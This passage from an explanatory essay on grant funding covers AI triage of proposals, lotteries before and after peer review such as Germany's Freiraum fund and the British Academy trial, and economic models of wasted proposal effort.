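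The NIH also rejects applications that AI has substantially developed. Rees and Wilsdon call such bans "impossible to enforce", which seems right, since a funder can rarely prove who wrote a paragraph. If only honest applicants followed the ban, it would put them at a disadvantage.

### Letting AI do the judging

Funders can also use AI to reduce the number of proposals that people read. In September 2026, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that CRANE, a British cybersecurity network funded by the national funder UK Research and Innovation, had used an AI tool to reject half the proposals in a call before anybody read them. After academics protested, CRANE agreed to review all the applications again, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026).

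The value of a tool like this depends on how well it identifies weak proposals, as with the shortlists for prize contests. If it is accurate, reviewers can spend twice as long on each remaining proposal. If it is no better than chance, the funder loses half of its best projects and could do as well by drawing lots openly. Testing the tool on proposals that reviewers have already scored would give some idea of its accuracy, but would also reward it for copying the reviewers' mistakes.

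Even an accurate tool would save only reviewers' time, because applicants would still write every proposal. In the British study of application costs, reviewers and panel members accounted for 11 per cent of the total, so halving their work would cut the total cost by about 5 per cent. Applicants could also run similar tools on their own drafts and revise until the scores were high enough, which would soon make the tool worse at distinguishing between proposals.

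Rees and Wilsdon would prefer funders to rely less on written proposals and more on the past work of researchers and their teams, with AI tools comparing the records and drawing up shortlists. Past work is harder to fake than a proposal, but judging by it would disadvantage newcomers, as would Gross and Bergstrom's idea of rewarding completed research. The approach therefore suits the ERC's Advanced Grants much better than its Starting Grants, where applications have surged. Someone who has just finished a doctorate may have only two or three papers, often written with a supervisor, and a panel would learn little by comparing them with the record of someone who has published for ten years.

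## The Freiraum fund: drawing lots before review

Germany's Foundation for Innovation in Higher Education draws lots for its Freiraum ("open space") programme before anyone writes a full proposal, whereas the European Research Council struggles with proposals that researchers have already written. Freiraum supports new ideas in university teaching with up to €400,000 per project over two years. About 280,000 people at German universities and colleges can apply, from doctoral students to professors and managers.

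In the first round, in 2022, the foundation took proposals in order of arrival and closed the call at 600. Since 2023, applicants have started by sending an expression of interest of 1,500 characters, or a little over 200 words. The foundation checks their eligibility, draws about 500 applicants at random and gives them seven weeks to write a full proposal of 9,000 characters. Two academics and a student review each proposal, and a committee makes the final choice.

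In 2024 the foundation received 6,033 expressions of interest. It accepted 5,792 as eligible, drew 500 by lot, received 461 full proposals and funded 152. About 2.5 per cent of expressions of interest led to a grant, compared with a third of full proposals.

### What the draw saved

Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025) surveyed the applicants and reviewers of the 2024 round for *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*. An applicant and any collaborators together spent nearly 11 hours on an expression of interest and 72 on a full proposal. Academic reviewers spent about two hours on each proposal. The researchers valued this time at €40 an hour, added the foundation's own work, and estimated that the round cost €4.2 million, or 8 per cent of its €50 million budget.

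Applicants reported how likely they would have been to write a full proposal without a draw, and their answers imply that roughly 70 per cent of the 6,033 would have done so. If each had spent as long on a proposal as the people who did write one, a round with ordinary review would have cost €13.1 million, or 26 per cent of the budget. By this estimate, the draw saved 68 per cent of that cost.

The draw probably saved time, but how much is uncertain. The hours for full proposals come from only 81 people's estimates of their own time, and those people knew they had about a one in three chance of winning. Under ordinary review the chance would have been about 3.5 per cent, and some applicants would have written less or given up. Teaching grants are also rare, so a draw may save less in fields where researchers have other funders. Still, the saving would vanish only if fewer than about 1,400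 people had written 72-hour proposals, which seems unlikely.

The cost of such a scheme depends on how many people apply, although Luebber and colleagues say it hardly does. By their figures, the expressions of interest cost about €2.6 million of the €4.2 million, so another 6,000 applicants would add about €2.6 million more. The cost of reviewing would not rise, because the foundation decides how many proposals it will read.

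### Who applied and what they thought of it

Women made up 41 per cent of applicants in 2022 and 45 per cent in both years with a draw. Their share of the winners rose from 38 per cent to 47 per cent. Short entries may have encouraged applications from people who could not spare two weeks for a proposal that would probably fail.

The evidence for this is weak, though. The 2022 round rewarded whoever could finish a proposal fastest, so it is a poor guide to how women would fare under ordinary review with a fixed deadline. Luebber and colleagues also used one-sided tests, which assume that the draw could not have lowered women's share. With the usual two-sided tests, the rise among applicants is still statistically significant but the rise among winners is not.

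Among applicants, 49.6 per cent preferred the draw and 47.8 per cent preferred ordinary review. Reviewers favoured the draw by 52 to 48. The survey told people that both methods would fund about 4 per cent of applicants, yet only a third of applicants thought the draw improved their own chances. If reviewers are accurate, most of the others were too optimistic, since ordinary review would improve the chances of only the few with the best projects. About a third thought the draw was fairer and a quarter expected it to fund better projects, but 84 per cent preferred it for the amount of work involved.

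These views come from the roughly 15 per cent of applicants who answered the survey. All of them had chosen to enter a draw, and people who dislike the idea may never have applied.

### Three places for a draw

Freiraum is no longer the only scheme that draws lots before review. The Research on Research Institute's *‘Lottery First’ methods* reports that Denmark's Villum Foundation has drawn lots among expressions of interest in its last two rounds of grants for unorthodox scientific ideas, because rising demand had lowered success rates.

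Other funders use a partial lottery, in which they review proposals first and then draw among those that meet a standard. New Zealand's Health Research Council does this for its Explorer Grants, which fund unconventional ideas. The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, has been trialling it since 2022 for its Small Research Grants of up to £10,000. According to the academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), about 60 per cent of applications meet the standard. Before the trial, researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage submitted 13 per cent of applications and won 11 per cent of grants. Since it began, they have submitted 19 per cent and won 17 per cent.

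Most of that change comes from who applied. The group's share of grants was two percentage points below its share of applications both before and after, and a fair draw could create such a gap only by chance. If the gap isn't due to chance, it arises when reviewers decide who meets the standard.

The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) uses a draw only to break ties. It tried this for postdoctoral fellowships from 2018 to 2020 and has allowed it in all its schemes since 2021. The president of its research council expected the draw to affect "only very few applications", according to the SNSF's *Drawing lots as a tie-breaker*. The current method, which the University of Zurich dates to 2022, combines the draw with a statistical ranking that helps to show which proposals are too close to separate. This spares a panel from arguing over differences it can't really see. The method does little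 for applicants, who still write full proposals and still gain by making them as strong as possible.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark has used a lottery to award larger sums. Its three-year trial, described in The Scientist's *Q&A*, combined the lottery with committee selection for some of its $500,000 and $800,000 grants.

### Why the share admitted matters

Gross and Bergstrom use their model of proposal writing to compare a partial lottery with a straight competition. Their example from the Australian section has 100 researchers, money for 15 grants and perfect judging. In a straight competition, the weakest of the 15 winners wastes time worth as much as the project.

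Now suppose the funder sets a standard that 45 researchers meet and then draws 15 of them. The weakest of the 45 has a project worth 0.50, so a one in three chance of funding it is worth 0.17. For exactly 45 researchers to meet the standard, meeting it must waste time worth 0.17 to this researcher. The others waste less, and the average for the 45 is 0.13, or 0.38 for every grant awarded.

If the funder's budget then shrinks to five grants, each qualifier's chance falls from a third to a ninth. The effort they are willing to waste falls in proportion, so the waste per grant is still 0.38. The benefit per grant of a partial lottery depends on the share of researchers it admits, not the number it funds. In a straight competition, the same cut from 15 grants to five would lower the gain per grant from 0.18 to 0.11.

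| How the funder awards 15 grants among 100 researchers | Average value of a funded project | Waste per grant | Gain per grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight competition | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| 45 qualify, in three equal tiers with odds of 3:2:1 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| 45 qualify, equal odds | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Draw among all 100 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

The draw funds less valuable projects, but its savings outweigh that loss. Gross and Bergstrom also study a tiered draw, which gives better proposals better odds. Its results fall between those of a simple draw and a contest without one.

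A pure draw does best here only because the model has a fixed number of researchers, each with a project worth at least 0.25. In a real fund with no standard, people with worthless projects would enter too.

The ranking also reverses with the long-tailed project values used earlier for the Australian grants. With those values, a straight competition for 15 grants gains over 70 per cent more per grant than a draw among 45 qualifiers.

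In the model, the total waste is the same whether the draw comes before or after the writing. Suppose the funder first draws a third of the 100 researchers and then funds the best 45 per cent of those. Fifteen people write proposals, and each is sure to win. Each therefore wastes three times as much as someone who faces a one-in-three draw after writing, but there are a third as many of them, so the total doesn't change.

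Real proposals differ from this because budgets, CVs and forms take about as long to prepare however poor the odds are. Drawing lots first spares most applicants that work. *Assessment lotteries*, from CoARA, a coalition for reforming research assessment, gives this as the main advantage of this kind of draw. Reviewers also have fewer proposals to read.

Freiraum funded about 30 per cent of the applicants it drew by lot. With the same illustrative project values, that would give a gain of 0.24 per grant, compared with 0.08 if all 5,792 eligible applicants had competed directly. Counting the effort of writing the expressions of interest would reduce the 0.24.

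### A draw that increases effort

Sponsors who want more effort from contestants can also have reason to draw lots. Valvassori Bolgè (2026), in *Optimal Large-Contest Design*, looks for the rule that gets the most total effort from a large field of equally able contestants when each extra unit of effort is harder than the last.

Suppose a prize is worth 100, one contestant in five can win, and effort x costs x². If the best performers win, contestants raise their effort until winning costs as much as the prize is worth. A fifth of them put in an effort of 10 and the rest drop out, so the average effort is 2. If the sponsor instead sets a standard of 4.47 and draws the winners by lot from those who meet it, each contestant has a one in five chance of winning, worth 20. Meeting the standard costs about 20, so everyone takes part and the average effort is 4.47.

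Contestants' average cost is 20 under both rules. The draw produces more total effort at that cost because each contestant's first units of effort cost the least, and everyone supplies them. Equal prizes raised total effort for the same reason in the Topcoder section.

This result requires fairly accurate judging. When scores are noisy, a little more effort raises a contestant's chance of meeting the standard only slightly, and a draw afterwards would weaken that incentive further. Suppose each score is the contestant's effort multiplied by a random factor whose logarithm follows a bell curve. In the example, the draw is best as long as at least about two thirds of scores are within a factor of two of the effort behind them. With larger errors, the sponsor should give the prizes to the top fifth. If two thirds of scores are within a factor of four, that rule gets an effort of about 3.2 from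 everyone, and a draw would get less.

### Why opposite aims lead to the same rule

Gross and Bergstrom want researchers to waste less time on proposals and measure the burden of that effort, while Valvassori Bolgè wants contestants to work as hard as possible and measures their total effort. Both end up with a standard and a draw because a straight competition drives a few people to extreme effort, which is the most burdensome kind.

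In Gross and Bergstrom's example, the draw improves both measures. The 15 researchers in the straight competition write proposals with a combined strength of 13.0 and waste 9.4. The 45 who qualify for the draw write proposals with a combined strength of 15.8 and waste 5.7, because 45 decent proposals take less time in total than 15 superb ones.

The two aims lead to different conclusions about draws when judging is noisy. Funders often defend draws by saying that reviewers can't rank good proposals reliably. Valvassori Bolgè points out that the effort argument implies the opposite, since more precise judging strengthens the case for a draw. But a funder that regards proposal writing as mostly waste doesn't mind weaker incentives to write. It cares about which projects it funds, and if reviewers can't tell good proposals apart, drawing lots among them loses little. Noisy judging is therefore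 a good reason for a draw in a grant competition, but not in a contest where the sponsor uses the entries.

### Does the research get worse?

Luebber and colleagues could not answer this in their Freiraum evaluation, because the foundation did not let them read the proposals and they did not follow up the projects. Reviewers said the proposals were about as good as they had expected, but they may have expected less from people chosen by lot.

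The Volkswagen Foundation's Experiment! scheme in Germany offers better evidence. It made 183 grants for risky ideas in science and engineering between 2013 and 2021, from more than 5,000 applications. In later rounds, a jury that did not know the applicants' names sorted a shortlist into top proposals, proposals good enough for a draw and the rest. The foundation funded some projects chosen by the jury and others drawn by lot. *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025), published by DORA, an initiative to improve research assessment, reports that the two groups had very similar publications, patents and later careers.

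This suggests that the jury could not tell which of the proposals it considered good would do best. It doesn't show that reviewers are useless, because staff and the jury had removed most applications before the draw. With 183 grants, the comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, even if the grants had been split evenly between the two groups. The jury's task was also unusually hard, because the foundation wanted ideas whose outcome nobody could predict.

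### A flood of entries

Expressions of interest for Freiraum rose from 4,918 in 2023 to 6,033 in 2024. The British Academy received more than 1,100 applications in its latest reported round, compared with about 600 before it introduced the draw. The draw may have encouraged people who expected reviewers to overlook them, but applications were rising at other funders too, so it can't be the only cause of the increase.

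When a funder draws lots after review, a surge of weak applications gives reviewers more proposals to read. When it draws lots first, their workload stays the same, but a smaller share of the projects drawn are strong. If 1,000 of 6,000 applicants have strong projects, a draw of 500 contains about 83 of them. If another 6,000 people with weak projects enter, it contains about 42, and the funder has to give more of its grants to weaker projects.

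AI tools make this more likely. An expression of interest now takes 11 hours, worth about €430, which keeps out people who are not serious. If a tool cut that cost to €40 and no more people entered, the total cost of the 2024 round would fall from €4.2 million to about €1.9 million. But if all 280,000 eligible people entered at €40 each, their entries alone would cost €11 million, and each person would have about a one in 1,800 chance of a grant.

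Groups can also get extra chances by having each member submit a slightly different project, much as false names earned extra money in the balloon hunt. Freiraum excludes identical or very similar entries from the same team. This works as long as copies can be recognized, which is less certain when a tool can rewrite an idea in seconds.

A funder could ask applicants for a qualification that takes years to acquire rather than for a text. *Journalism grants fund great work* (Cutts, 2026) proposes small grants that would pay reporters to prepare larger applications. The funder would check their past articles and draw the winners by lot from those who qualified. Nobody would have to write a project description, but newcomers without a portfolio would be shut out.

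### Trust and reviewers' judgement

A draw may be harder to defend to taxpayers than a ranking, and Gross and Bergstrom concede that it may be politically untenable. Applicants have accepted draws more calmly than that suggests. The DORA account mentions no complaints to the Volkswagen Foundation and says that doubtful jury members were eventually persuaded. *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (Times Higher Education, 2025) reports the British Academy head's view that rejected applicants find the outcome easier to accept. That is plausible, since losing a draw doesn't imply that an applicant's work is bad. But these funders are reporting on their own schemes, and most of the grants are small. Researchers might be less content with a draw for a grant they need to keep a laboratory open.

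Some researchers object in principle to drawing lots. Nauta's *Lottery proposals* (2026) opens with a spoof application for a chip that would end global warming and secure world peace, and argues that science will suffer if funders discourage expert judgement. By contrast, The Transmitter's *How about adding an element of chance to grant review?* (2026) argues that luck has always played a part in choosing among proposals above a certain quality, and that a draw makes this explicit and saves time.

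Nauta's objection is strongest against a draw before review. Freiraum discards more than nine in ten eligible ideas without any expert assessing them, so an outstanding idea has the same 9 per cent chance of reaching the reviewers as a poor one. Applicants who lose the draw also get no comments that could help them improve. A partial lottery keeps the expert check and the possibility of feedback, but applicants have to write a full proposal. A funder can also support the few proposals that reviewers agree are outstanding and draw lots among the other good ones, which makes sense if reviewers can recognise the best.

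A partial lottery can help test whether they can. If reviewers score all the proposals above the standard before the draw, the funder can later check whether those with higher scores led to better research. In a straight competition, the funder mostly sees the results of the proposals with the highest scores. But the test is slow. The British Academy has extended its trial to 2028, partly because its grants last up to two years and the first three years were too short to show what the research had achieved.
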